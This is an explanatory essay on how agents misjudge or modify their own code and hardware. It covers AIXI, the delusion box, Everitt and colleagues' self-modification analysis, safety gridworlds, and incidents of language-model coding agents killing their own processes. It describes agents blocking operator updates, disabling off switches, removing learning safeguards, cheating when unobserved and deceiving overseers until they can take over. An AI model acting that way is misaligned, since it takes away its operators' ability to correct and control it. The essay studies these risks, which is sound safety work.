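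- Only the original program or a simpleton can ever run. The simpleton always takes the same action, always proposes itself as the next program and sets the box to give a reward of 0.
- The agent can still see what is really happening in the world while the box changes its reward.
- The agent already knows how its environment works and plans perfectly.

As long as the original program runs, every reward is 1, because a perfect planner would never set the box to anything less. When the simpleton runs, every reward is 0. The agent therefore maximises its reward by maximising the survival of its original program. An agent built to work in a factory no longer has any reason to do that work, since it can't raise a reward that is already 1. It does have a reason to protect its program, for example by locking the server room.

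Ring and Orseau offer this as an "argument" rather than a full proof. They think it is reasonable to assume that a learning agent would end up behaving the same way, and that the result has meaning beyond its special conditions.

If the simpleton left the box set to 1, its reward would be 1 whichever program was running. It would then have no reason to protect its code, because it values its program only as a means to reward. In practice it may still have a reason, because operators who caught it cheating would presumably switch off the box when they replaced the program.

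By contrast, an agent that seeks knowledge wants observations it can't predict, and the box can only show it what it has told the box to show. It still guards its program, since it would learn nothing if it became a simpleton, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it, so it keeps investigating the world. An agent that seeks correct predictions has a harder choice, because the box can supply perfectly predictable observations, but these would hide any approaching threat to the agent's code.

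*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes the argument about reward further, claiming that an agent that might tamper with its reward in the future already has a strong reason to preserve itself and to deceive people, who would shut it down if they discovered the plan. The agent would therefore wait until it could take over. This argument also concerns what would be rational for an agent that actually aims at reward. It further assumes that the agent can defeat the people who run it, whereas Ring and Orseau's argument requires only a world with two programs.

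### Three ways to value a rewrite

Some agents have a utility function that measures something other than reward, such as games won, and a rewrite could change that function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents whose every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function for the next step. Ordinary learning doesn't count as a rewrite in this model, because it changes the agent's behaviour but not its policy.

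Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by how they value the future. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that point. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it expects each later action to come from whatever policy it has by then. In symbols, the three values of an action are

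$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u_{t+1} + \gamma\, V^{\pi}\,\bigr] \\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u_{t} + \gamma\, V^{\pi}\,\bigr] \\
Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u_{t} + \gamma\, V^{\pi_{t+1}}\,\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

where $u_t$ and $u_{t+1}$ are the present and next utility functions, $\pi$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ are the present and next policies, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the possible percepts. Each $V$ is the value of the later steps, calculated in the same way as the $Q$ on its line. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less.

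Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives 1 whatever happens. Suppose the agent has ten games left, wins 60% of its games and gets 1 point per win, with no discounting. With the new utility function, it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose it would win none.

The hedonistic agent expects 10 points if it types the command, because every game will then count as a success, and 6 if it doesn't, so it types the command. The ignorant agent counts only wins and expects to keep playing by its present policy whether or not it types the command. It therefore expects 6 points either way and is indifferent. The realistic agent also counts only wins, but it foresees that the changed program will play badly. It expects 0 points if it types the command and 6 if it doesn't,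 so it leaves its utility function alone.

The ignorant agent makes the Cartesian error about its own policy. It may know the rules of chess, the interface and how the command changes the program file, but when it looks ahead to the third game, it still imagines its present self choosing the moves. AIXI's formula similarly inserts a perfect choice at every later step. Everitt and colleagues note that agents with a dualistic picture of the world are typically ignorant in this way, and that an agent could model self-modification correctly yet still evaluate its future as if its present self would be choosing. Giving AIXI a scanner for its own transistors therefore might not fix the error.

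The ignorant agent's indifference offers it little protection. If the operators gave it 0.1 points for trying new commands, it would expect 6.1 points from typing this one and 6 from not typing it, so it would type the command and end up with 0.1.

The differences are clearer if the agent can also install a better method for choosing moves, which would raise its success rate to 90%, or a new goal of letting its opponent win:

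| Change | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Utility is always 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Better moves, same goal | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Let the opponent win | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent likes the last change because losing on purpose is easy, and every loss would then count as a success. It sees no benefit in changing to better moves, because it also expects its present policy to keep choosing its moves.

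Only the realistic values match the number of games the agent will win. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since such an agent maximises the measure that defines good performance. They also prove the less obvious result that the agent's successors will be just as good. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, it will switch only to policies that act optimally by its original utility function.

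The agent gives every possible percept some probability, so switching to a policy that would make a worse choice after even one of them would lower its expected total. A perfect maximiser therefore doesn't switch to such a policy. Any policy it does choose must be as good as the present one, and the same reasoning applies to that policy's choice of a successor. The agent can still install a program that makes the same choices with less computing time.

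Bill Hibbard's earlier paper *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement will not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that this also holds for ignorant agents, since an agent that requires a strict improvement won't make a change it is indifferent to. But a bonus of 0.1 points would look like a strict improvement to the ignorant chess player. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't depend on how they break ties.

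### What foresight still requires

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows which of its actions will change its program and what the changed program will do. A realistic agent that mistook its program files for spare copies would delete them as readily as AIXI would. However, it could learn from the mistake if someone restored it from a backup, or avoid it by reading a manual. Learning that a certain file holds its policy would change its forecast of its own later actions, whereas no fact can do this for AIXI. The realistic way of valuing the future therefore removes the structural error, leaving only the agent's ignorance of facts it could learn.

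The theorem also doesn't cover changes to the agent's percepts. The realistic chess player leaves its utility function alone, but it might still alter the chessboard program to report a win after every game. Ring and Orseau's delusion box is a tool for this kind of cheating.

A realistic agent also has to trust its record of the past. In their work on memory, Orseau and Ring show that an agent can detect some forged records by recomputing its choices, the same check that hardened AIXI uses. If the record contains an action that the agent would not have taken, the record is false. But the environment can evade this check. It lets the record grow by, say, 100 steps, deletes the last 50 and changes the final observation that remains. The agent chose all of the remaining actions before that observation, so they pass the check. The environment can repeat this forever, and the agent will plan its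 rewrites from a false record.

A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps. But Orseau and Ring argue that some environments could keep deceiving a reward-seeking agent, because the agent's behaviour eventually becomes predictable enough for the environment to write a complete false record that passes the check.

### Small errors that grow

The theorem about safe successors applies to an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) prove in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that even a nearly perfect agent can make seriously harmful changes to itself.

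They consider an agent whose first choice falls short of the best possible expected total by at most $\varepsilon$. Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. After the agent has been free to rewrite itself for a while, its expected loss from step $t$ onwards, compared with leaving its original policy in charge from there, can be as large as

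$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where the second term is the most that any agent could collect from that step on.

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. At the start, it counts a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. An agent that tolerates an error of $\varepsilon$ may therefore choose a successor that does severe damage, as long as the damage comes late enough.

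For example, let $\gamma$ be 0.9, so an agent can collect at most 10 points, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. The possible loss passes 0.1 points at step 23 and 1 point at step 45. At step 67 it reaches the full 10 points, so the successor may be completely useless from then on. Discounted back to the start, this is still a loss of at most 0.01 points. The possible loss reaches its maximum by step 9 if $\gamma$ is 0.5, and by step 918 if $\gamma$ is 0.99.

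The agent's designers might care more about the distant future than the agent does. Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may have introduced the discount factor only because long-term planning takes too much computation. In that case, the designers would care about step 67 as much as step 1.

Other kinds of error don't grow in this way. Suppose an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step. With a $\gamma$ of 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 points out of 10, and this limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. If its predictions are wrong by up to one percentage point instead, the limit is about 1.65 points. A wrong discount factor also causes a loss that doesn't increase over time. Unlike an agent that chooses its successor carelessly, these agents choose perfectly by their own slightly mistaken standards, so they have no reason to choose a successor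 that is worse by those standards.

These are worst-case limits. Tětek and colleagues show that some agents come close to them, but not that a typical agent would. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any step, and that nobody corrects it. They suspect that more realistic kinds of error would have similar effects in the long run, and call for further work to check. Knowing how often it made mistakes might help the agent, but its reasoning about those mistakes would be subject to the same errors.

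A stricter safeguard is to require a proof before each rewrite. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which Everitt and colleagues use as an example, may rewrite any part of its source code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. This rule would exclude careless successors, but it is difficult to apply because the machine has to prove claims about a program that will also be proving claims.

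Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, warn that an agent's reasoning about its successors runs into the limits of self-reference. If the reasoning is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent, and the agent may approve obviously bad changes. An agent whose reasoning is too weak can't approve even obviously good ones.

### Protecting the program from its owners

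The foresight that prevents accidents also gives an agent a reason to resist its operators. Suppose the chess program's operators are about to install an update that will make it let beginners win. The program could block the update, but that would take the time of one game, leaving it with 0.6 fewer wins on average. A realistic agent expects 5.4 wins if it blocks the update and none if it doesn't, so it blocks it. An ignorant agent expects to keep winning after the update. It expects 5.4 wins if it blocks the update and 6 if it doesn't, so it lets the operators proceed.

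Suppose a virus is about to ruin the program's play, and blocking it would also take one game. The numbers are the same as before, so the realistic agent stops the virus and the ignorant one lets it in. Neither calculation distinguishes the operators from the virus, so an agent that protects itself from the virus will also resist its operators unless its designers add something more.

Everitt and colleagues say the main risk of realistic agents is that they will resist modification. Their theorem doesn't establish this by itself, because in their model only the agent can change its program. In Ring and Orseau's model, the environment can change it too, and an agent that foresees this will prefer actions that make unwelcome changes less likely.

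A realistic agent's resistance to a change depends on how the change would affect its present goal. It would welcome an update that raised its success rate to 90%, and would even give up two games to get it, because winning 90% of the remaining eight is better than the 6 wins it would otherwise expect. But it would resist a change to the goal itself. This is a problem for the designers, who are most likely to want such a change when they have specified the original goal badly.

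The agent might also remove safeguards that its designers built in. For example, the designers could let its utility function change as it learned what people wanted. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to modify itself so that it no longer learns, because it judges the future by its current utility function. It might also remove any extra exploration that lowered its expected utility, although Leike and Hutter recommended such exploration as a remedy for false beliefs.

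Designers could make the utility function penalise every change the agent makes to itself. But Everitt and colleagues note that some changes are useful, such as those that save computing time, and that it may be hard to allow only these. Such a penalty also wouldn't make the agent accept changes by its operators. That requires corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct the agent's goals, knowledge or behaviour. In 2020, Tětek and colleagues considered the problem of making powerful AI reliably corrigible far from solved. Their own result makes the problem more pressing, because people could correct an agent's small errors before they grow, if the agent let them.

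Leaving the agent ignorant would not solve the problem either. An ignorant agent would let its operators change its program, but it would also let in the virus and might delete its own files. It might still resist being switched off. AIXI can expect its percepts to stop, and as long as its rewards are positive, it has a reason to prevent that, even if it would not resist a rewrite.

Hardened AIXI could acquire a similar motive from the magnet tests. Once it has learned that a magnet near its processor spoils its movements, it has a reason to keep magnets away, including those its engineers are holding. In Wyeth's plan, the agent can't act on this reason during the tests because it doesn't have powerful limbs yet.

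## Why does the error stay harmless until the agent can reach its own code, weights or servers?

Engineers following Wyeth's plan would withhold powerful limbs from the agent until they had finished their tests. Many programs always work under a similar restriction. A chess program can move its pieces, but no move in chess opens the program's own files or switches off its computer. A Cartesian chess program would have a false picture of its hardware, but it could play for years without losing a game because of that error.

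### Two models with the same predictions

Demski and Garrabrant write that Alexei, their video-game player, can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom. As long as nothing in the game can alter his brain, this false belief never causes him to predict the game wrongly.

Suppose a tester has a record of everything an agent perceived and did over $n$ steps. She wants to know whether the record fits a Cartesian model of the agent or an embedded one. Both models give the record a probability of the form

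$$P(\text{record}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_t(a_t \mid h_t)\;\mu(e_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history before step $t$, $\mu$ is the probability of each percept, and $\pi_t$ is the rule that chooses the action at step $t$. In the Cartesian model, $\pi_t$ is the agent's original policy at every step. In the embedded model, it is whatever rule the machine is running by then, which may be damaged or missing.

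If nothing can change the substrate, the machine runs the original policy at every step. Each factor is then the same in both products, so Bayes' rule leaves the models' relative weights unchanged, no matter how many steps pass. The two models also predict the same rewards for every plan, so they recommend the same actions.

Langlois and Everitt prove a related result about learning algorithms. An algorithm can look for the policy with the highest total reward, or it can solve the equation behind Q-learning, which assumes that the agent takes the best action at every later step. In an ordinary environment, both methods lead to an optimal policy. They can lead to different policies only when something causes the action carried out to differ from the one the policy chose.

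The argument holds only if the agent chooses as well as it expects to. The slow machine that found the best button only 60% of the time would earn less than it predicted in every test. A tester who compared its predicted and actual earnings would notice this shortfall, which would not appear in a machine that works as designed.

### How large the error becomes

Now suppose that an action has a probability $q$ of changing the substrate. The Cartesian agent overestimates the value of this action by

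$$\text{error} = q\,\bigl(V_{\text{intact}} - V_{\text{changed}}\bigr)$$

where $V_{\text{intact}}$ is the later reward that the agent would earn with its machine intact, and $V_{\text{changed}}$ is what the changed machine will earn. (This assumes that the agent is right about everything else and that later steps carry no further risk.) If $q$ is 0, so is the error, however wrong the agent is about its hardware.

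For the agent that deleted its own files, $q$ was 1. It expected 4.5 points from the nine later steps and got none, which accounts for the whole difference between the 5.1 points it predicted and the 0.6 it received.

Even a small $q$ can matter, because the error grows with the number of steps the agent has left. With 1,000 steps left, the agent expects 499.5 points after the deletion. If $q$, the chance of deleting its own program, is only 0.1%, the error is about 0.5 points. Deleting the files looks only 0.1 points better than keeping them, so the error is large enough to make the agent choose wrongly.

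The error is negative when a change would improve the machine, which is why a Cartesian agent undervalues upgrades.

Engineers might test the file-deleting agent by copying the server's files to a second machine and connecting the delete command to the copy, while the agent keeps running on the first machine. The agent deletes the copied files, collects 0.6 points and earns 0.5 in each of the next nine steps, for a total of 5.1, as it predicted. When the engineers connect the same agent to the real server, it again predicts 5.1 but earns only 0.6.

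An embedded agent that knew it was working on a copy would also delete the files, so this test cannot distinguish it from a Cartesian agent. If the embedded agent were unsure whether the files were a copy, deleting them would be worth $0.6 + 4.5c$ points, where $c$ is the probability it gives to their being a copy. It would leave them alone unless $c$ was above 97.8%, while the Cartesian agent would still delete them. A convincing decoy could therefore expose the Cartesian agent, but only by making it seem that the agent could reach its own files.

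A better test runs the agent on the same disposable machine as the files. The deletion then stops the agent's process, and the engineers see the mistake but lose only one copy of the agent.

### Ten thousand clean episodes

Suppose that an agent has completed 10,000 test episodes without a failure, all of them on tasks that gave it no way to reach its host, the machine it runs on. Medical researchers face a similar question when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the usual answer. If the true failure rate is $\pi$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-\pi)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

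$$\pi_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 10,000 episodes, the bound is 0.03%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials, gives the same figure.

But the agent's users may give it tasks that differ from those in the tests. Suppose 2% of their tasks offer a route to the host, and the agent takes that route half the time, damaging itself each time it does. It then fails on 1% of all tasks. Over 10,000 deployed tasks, that makes 100 failures, about 33 times the upper bound of 3 estimated from the tests.

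The formula is correct, but it applies only to tasks like those in the tests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes the same point about drugs, where the rule of three applies to the population that the researchers studied. The rule also works for a subgroup, such as patients of a certain age, if one counts only those patients. The subgroup that matters here is tasks with a route to the host. The engineers have tested none of these, so their 10,000 episodes are consistent with any failure rate on them from 0 to 100%.

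A much smaller test with different tasks would have been more likely to reveal the error. If the engineers had used the same mix of tasks as the users, 300 episodes would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. If every task had given the agent a way to reach the host, five episodes would have had a 97% chance.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment does no harm. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. These questions also matter for agents, because some programs keep running from memory after their files are gone and fail only at the next restart. If the episode ends before that restart, the tester records no harm.

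### Code, weights and servers

In a present-day AI agent, ordinary program code passes percepts to the neural network, carries out the actions the network returns and stores the record. An agent that can edit this code can change what its own outputs do. It might rename a command while the network still issues the old name, or shorten the stored record to save space and lose a door code it contained. The process may keep running after such a change, so $V_{\text{changed}}$ can be anything from 0 to more than the agent earned before. Programmers can at least compare the old code with the new and often foresee the effect.

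An agent with access to its weights can alter its own skills, and its goals if it has any. Langlois and Everitt include compression among the changes their model covers, since storing a policy in less memory can introduce errors. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time and gets 1 point per success. Its operators offer it 1.5 points for freeing memory, so it spends one of its ten remaining steps compressing its weights. Assuming its success rate won't change, it predicts 1.5 points plus 8.1 from the other nine steps, or 9.6 in total, against 9 if it leaves the weights alone. But compression has lowered its success rate to 60%, so it earns 6.9 on average. Because the agent still runs and its weights are only a long list of numbers, the operators would probably have to test it on some tasks to find out what it had lost.

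An agent with control of its server can stop its own computation. This is the anvil case, with a $V_{\text{changed}}$ of 0 unless someone restarts the agent. The agent can do this without targeting its own program. For example, it might close programs that use a lot of memory, and its own process may be the largest of them. If the server also holds the backups, a single command could destroy both the agent and the means of restoring it.

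Access can be indirect. An agent with no permission to touch the server might still be able to email the technician who looks after it, or find a password in a document. So $q$ depends on everything the agent's actions could lead to, and can't be determined from a list of the files it may edit.

### Whisky and gold

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind tried to capture self-modification in a small computer game. They note that earlier theory had covered agents that modify themselves directly and can predict the result, but had mostly left out agents that change themselves through actions in the world without at first knowing the effects.

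Their test was the original whisky experiment, which Langlois and Everitt later ran on a smaller grid. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the gold, which ends the episode. It loses 1 point for each step and gets 5 for drinking a flask of whisky on the way. Drinking the whisky raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its moves become random. The agent can see whether it has drunk the whisky.

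Leike and colleagues trained a program called Rainbow for a million steps with the rule from Q-learning, and it learned to drink the whisky. With the rule from Sarsa instead, it learned to walk around the flask. For a clean comparison, they had switched off a feature that adds up the rewards from three actual steps before falling back on the program's optimistic estimate. They mention that with this feature on, the Q-learning version quickly learns to avoid the whisky, so a little evidence about what the drunk agent actually does was enough to remove the failure.

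Their explanation was that Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it learns about the best policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is on-policy and learns about the policy it follows. Langlois and Everitt showed that this explanation is wrong, since one on-policy version of Sarsa also drinks. They also proved that Q-learning converges to the values that would be correct if nothing interfered with its actions, provided it tries every action in every situation infinitely often. More training on damaged episodes therefore doesn't correct the mistake.

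An agent's failure to account for interference with its actions can be useful. Langlois and Everitt also tested their four algorithms in a game where a supervisor may interrupt the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. The two algorithms that drank the whisky left the switch alone. The two that avoided the whisky also disabled the switch, because they account for interference with their actions whether it comes from whisky or a supervisor.

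Researchers have since given the game to language models, with conflicting results. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. He told the models that the whisky was an "item" worth 5 points and didn't mention the random moves. Each model wrote out all its moves in advance. Without feedback from earlier episodes, both models kept taking the item and typically scored about 1 point. After reflecting on the rewards from three episodes, they walked around it and typically scored 44.

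The models seem to have taken the item out of ignorance. An embedded agent given the same description would also have taken it, because nothing suggested it was harmful. The models then corrected themselves from reward alone, which Q-learning failed to do in a million steps.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had four models choose one move at a time without telling them about rewards or dangers. The models' average scores ranged from 43.8 to 47.9, and Çağatan and Zhao consider the game nearly solved. There is some reason to doubt this, because the whisky may have had little effect on the highest-scoring model. In Gallego's version, the detour around the whisky takes six steps and earns 44 points. If the two grids have the same layout, an average of 47.9 must include the 5 points for whisky, and an agent that then made nine out of ten moves at random would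 rarely score so high. Leike and colleagues left one of their own agents out of this test because it had no exploration rate for the whisky to raise, and language models don't normally have one either.

Çağatan and Zhao show that a good score can mislead. In their off-switch game, a Qwen model scored almost perfectly on a measure of whether it resists interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for something to collect. After the tile shut it down, it concluded that it must have picked the tile up.

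None of these games gives an agent access to the code or hardware it actually runs on. The whisky scrambles the agent's moves on the grid but doesn't damage the learning algorithm or the server that runs the language model. The games therefore test whether an agent can learn that an action spoils its later moves, but not whether it would recognise its own program files.

### What a reset hides

Leike and colleagues reset each game at the start of every episode. In another of their games, a robot crosses an island to reach a goal. The robot isn't waterproof, so stepping into the water breaks it and ends the episode. Both of their learning programs solved this game, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. With real robots, each program would have destroyed more than 100 of them.

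Resets help an agent learn about destruction by letting it see what happened and try again, which is how Gallego's models learned to avoid the whisky. But resets also make destruction look minor, since the agent loses at most the rest of one episode.

Suppose the file-deleting agent trains in episodes of ten steps and gets 0.5 points for each ordinary step. If it deletes its files at the tenth step, it gets 0.6 points for that step, which raises the episode's total from 5.0 to 5.1. The deletion stops the process, but the episode was over anyway, and the engineers restore everything before the next one. Over thousands of episodes, the agent learns to finish each one by deleting its files.

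Deleting the files is the best policy as long as someone restores them, so this agent doesn't have to be Cartesian to learn the habit. An evolution strategy would learn it too, although it scores whole policies by the reward they actually bring and makes no assumption about later choices. So would an embedded agent that cared only about the current episode.

Now suppose the engineers deploy the agent for 1,000 steps without resets. It still deletes its files at step 10, so it ends up with 5.1 points instead of 500. A service that automatically restarts crashed programs can hide the problem as the resets did, until the agent destroys something the restart needs.

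Engineers could let damage carry over between episodes and judge the agent by its total reward. Tests would take longer and require a new copy of the agent after each fatal mistake, but the results would then include the reward lost when the agent is destroyed.

### Leaks in the boundary

An agent's false picture of the world can also lose it reward when none of its actions touches its hardware. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a large environment may contain copies of the agent. Alexander and colleagues, for example, built rooms that simulated the agent.

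Langlois and Everitt built a similar trap, in which an agent can do a task honestly for 2 points or cheat for 3. A supervisor first runs the agent's policy in a simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort the real task, and the agent gets −3 points. A Q-learning agent learned to cheat in both places, so the supervisor kept catching it. It estimated that cheating was worth 3 points, but it kept getting −3. An agent trained with an evolution strategy behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated in the real task. Langlois and Everitt suggest that developers might prefer the Q-learning agent, since its failure reveals that the reward favours cheating.

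So the two models make the same predictions only if the agent's policy affects the world solely through its actions. The substrate must also stay the same whatever the agent does, and strictly speaking, no physical computer meets this condition. Every calculation gives off heat, and a processor that gets too hot slows down or shuts off. The agent also uses memory and fills the disk with logs, although it never chose filling the disk as an action.

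If every action uses the same amount of space, the agent overestimates the value of each one equally and its choice doesn't change. The error matters once the agent can free up space. Suppose it has ten steps left at 0.5 points each, but the disk has room for only four more steps of logs. Clearing the logs takes one step and earns nothing. The Cartesian agent predicts 5.0 points if it carries on and 4.5 if it clears them, so it carries on. The disk fills up, the process stops, and the agent earns 2.0 points. It could learn from experience that rewards end when the disk is full, but not if the testers wipe the disk after every episode.

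Test isolation can also fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports contact among about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another in a test. A disposable copy protects the real server only as long as the barrier between them holds. With 1,000 steps left, the file-deleting agent makes a mistake whenever it runs a command with more than a 0.02% chance of reaching its own program, so a barrier that fails once in 1,000 deletions (0.1%) is five times too weak.

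## Do today's language-model agents make this mistake?

Most of today's AI agents consist of a language model and software that carries out the model's commands. The model was trained on a great deal of text about computers, and it can explain that killing a process stops the program, including the program that the model runs in. AIXI's formula cannot represent the possibility that its own program will be stopped. Language-model agents have still killed their own processes, either because they share AIXI's error or because something simpler went wrong.

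### A model that predicts its own actions

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, one small piece (or token) at a time. It gives a whole text the probability

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where each $x$ is a token. When the model works as an agent, the text is the record of its session, which contains its commands as well as their results. So the model assigns probabilities to its own actions, which AIXI's programs can't do. A language model can predict that no more commands will follow one that shuts down the machine. In the vocabulary of Meulemans and colleagues, this is closer to a belief about a universe than to one about an environment.

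The model also has no equivalent of AIXI's later maxima. It issues a command that its training has made likely, sometimes after writing out a plan. A plan like "Stop the servers, rebuild the app, run the tests" assumes that the agent will still be running after the first step. But the model can revise the plan to remove that assumption, whereas AIXI has to keep its maxima whatever it learns.

The argument against AIXI therefore doesn't carry over directly, though a language-model agent could still learn the Cartesian error as a habit. If someone always restores the machines it trains on, its training gives little evidence that it can break them. The software around the model could also cause the error. Suppose a planning program gets possible commands from the model and scores each one by assuming that the agent will choose the best command at every later step. The program would overrate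 fatal commands, as AIXI does.

### General knowledge and a particular machine

In 2022, someone asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, for the source code at its own web address. The model had no access to that code. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), it made up code that called a large language model with properties similar to its own, so it was right about the kind of system it was.

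*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) defines "situational awareness" as the ability to connect general information about the world with the details of one's own circumstances. For example, an agent that is about to kill a process needs to know whether the process is its own.

An agent can't learn its own process number from its training data, because the operating system assigns the number when the process starts, after that data was collected. But an agent that can run commands can usually look the number up. Its own software starts each command, directly or through another program, so the agent can trace the chain of parent processes from a command back to itself. At least one user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has written a script that does this so that Claude can end its own session when asked to exit.

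An agent depends on more than its process. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) defines an agent as an isolated running environment with a model session, passwords for its tools, a buffer for recent text and a stored memory. These parts can be on different machines. A coding agent on a laptop typically sends its text to a model on the provider's servers, so killing the local program ends the session but doesn't damage the model's weights. The agent also loses its place in the task unless the software saved a record of the session.

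### How much of itself an agent can reach

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI agents, shows how much access some agents now have. It connects a language model to messaging apps, memory files, tools and a scheduler through a program called the gateway. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), an OpenClaw agent typically has the same privileges as the person whose computer it runs on. It can access its own source code and executable files, and by default its main session is not isolated from the rest of the machine.

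*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make such agents fail. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own disk. The agents could run any command, and some had administrator rights. All of them could also edit the files that held their memories and operating instructions. OpenClaw feeds these files to the model at every turn.

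These agents run commands themselves, whereas older chatbots could only describe a command and leave the user to decide whether to run it. The agents can reach almost everything they depend on except the model's weights, which are usually on someone else's server.

### Killing every process called "node"

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, was building an app on a Windows computer and needed to stop a running copy of the app before rebuilding it. It listed every process called "node" or "dotnet" that had started in the last three hours and killed them all. Node and dotnet are programs that run other programs, and one of the node processes was running Copilot CLI itself.

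The agent's instructions told it to kill processes only by a specific number, never by name. Its command passed the numbers, but the agent had looked them up by name, which the rule didn't explicitly cover. The next two commands returned a message that a tool had been interrupted. The agent took this for an ordinary glitch, as it had on an earlier turn. It realised what had happened only after the user asked whether it was still there.

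The write-up of this incident is in the first person, and the agent apparently wrote it. It recommends checking, before killing a process, that the process is neither Copilot CLI's own nor one of its ancestors. It doesn't specify exactly which process died, but some of the agent's software must have survived, because the agent kept receiving error messages.

This account includes the idea that a certain process carries out the agent's choices and that killing that process interrupts them. AIXI could not have written the account, because its hypotheses lack this idea. The account is fairly good evidence that the model can represent the fact, but weaker evidence that the fact guides the model's actions, since explaining an accident afterwards is easier than foreseeing it.

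Not knowing that its program ran on node would not be enough to explain the agent's mistake. Suppose that finishing the job is worth 10 points, and that killing every process on the list, instead of finding the right one, saves time worth 0.2 points. If the agent gives probability $p$ to its own process being on the list, the shortcut loses it $10p$ points on average, so it is worth taking only if $p$ is below 2%. An agent that didn't know what its program ran on should have given a much higher probability, since many coding tools run on node, and it could have checked.

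So the agent probably didn't weigh the risk at all. This is a lapse: the agent fails to use a fact that it knows or could easily find out. People have lapses too, such as when they saw through a branch they are leaning on. To an observer, a lapse can look exactly like the Cartesian error, because in both cases the agent plans as if nothing could interrupt it.

Killing every node process also crashes Antigravity, Google's coding environment, along with the agent inside it. But not every crash of this kind is evidence about the agent's beliefs. SynapseAI's *Background process termination crashes Claude Code in Docker containers* describes Claude Code running inside a container, a closed-off environment on a computer, and crashing when Claude stopped a program it had started in the background. Claude Code also crashed when the user stopped the program by hand, but starting the program in a separate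 session prevented the crash. An agent that knew its own process number and avoided it would still have crashed here, so the fault seems to lie in the software.

### Restarted by its own settings

An OpenClaw agent can also interrupt itself by editing a settings file, because some changes take effect only when the gateway restarts, and the agent's session runs through the gateway. In *Gateway Restart Behavior*, Cai (2026) recalls a conversation going quiet mid-session. A settings change had triggered a restart, which the gateway delayed to let work in progress finish. When the time limit passed, the gateway restarted anyway.

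Cai works on distributed systems and knew that restarting a program interrupts it, but he didn't expect this change to cause a restart. An agent that edits the same setting without foreseeing the restart may be missing the same fact, and we wouldn't say Cai had left the gateway out of his picture of the world. The delay makes the connection harder to learn, because he and the agent may have done several other things in the meantime.

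Some agents have repeated the mistake in a loop. SynapseAI's *Bug* (2026) reproduces a report that a coding agent called Owen filed on behalf of an OpenClaw user in March 2026. The user's agent was setting up a new model provider. When it wrote the new settings, the gateway restarted and killed it. The instruction was still in the queue, so when the agent came back it wrote the settings again, causing another restart. The suggested fixes were to delete the settings file after each restart or to let the user make such changes.

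This loop doesn't require a false view of the self. A person who forgot each attempt would also keep trying, however well they understood restarts. *Episodic memory in AI agents* argues that a model without memories of particular events can have only very limited situational awareness, because learning its own limits sometimes requires recalling what it did and how that turned out. A fatal command is especially hard to learn from because it can end the session before the agent records the result.

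A note on disk would survive the restart. Cai advises against letting a chat session supervise a repair that will shut down the gateway the session depends on, and recommends leaving the repair to a person or to a separate program that records its progress before stopping the gateway. OpenClaw's software checks direct edits to the settings file and rejects invalid ones. This protects the gateway from a broken file even if the agent doesn't know what the file is for, but a valid change can still cause a restart.

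### A mailbox and a desktop computer

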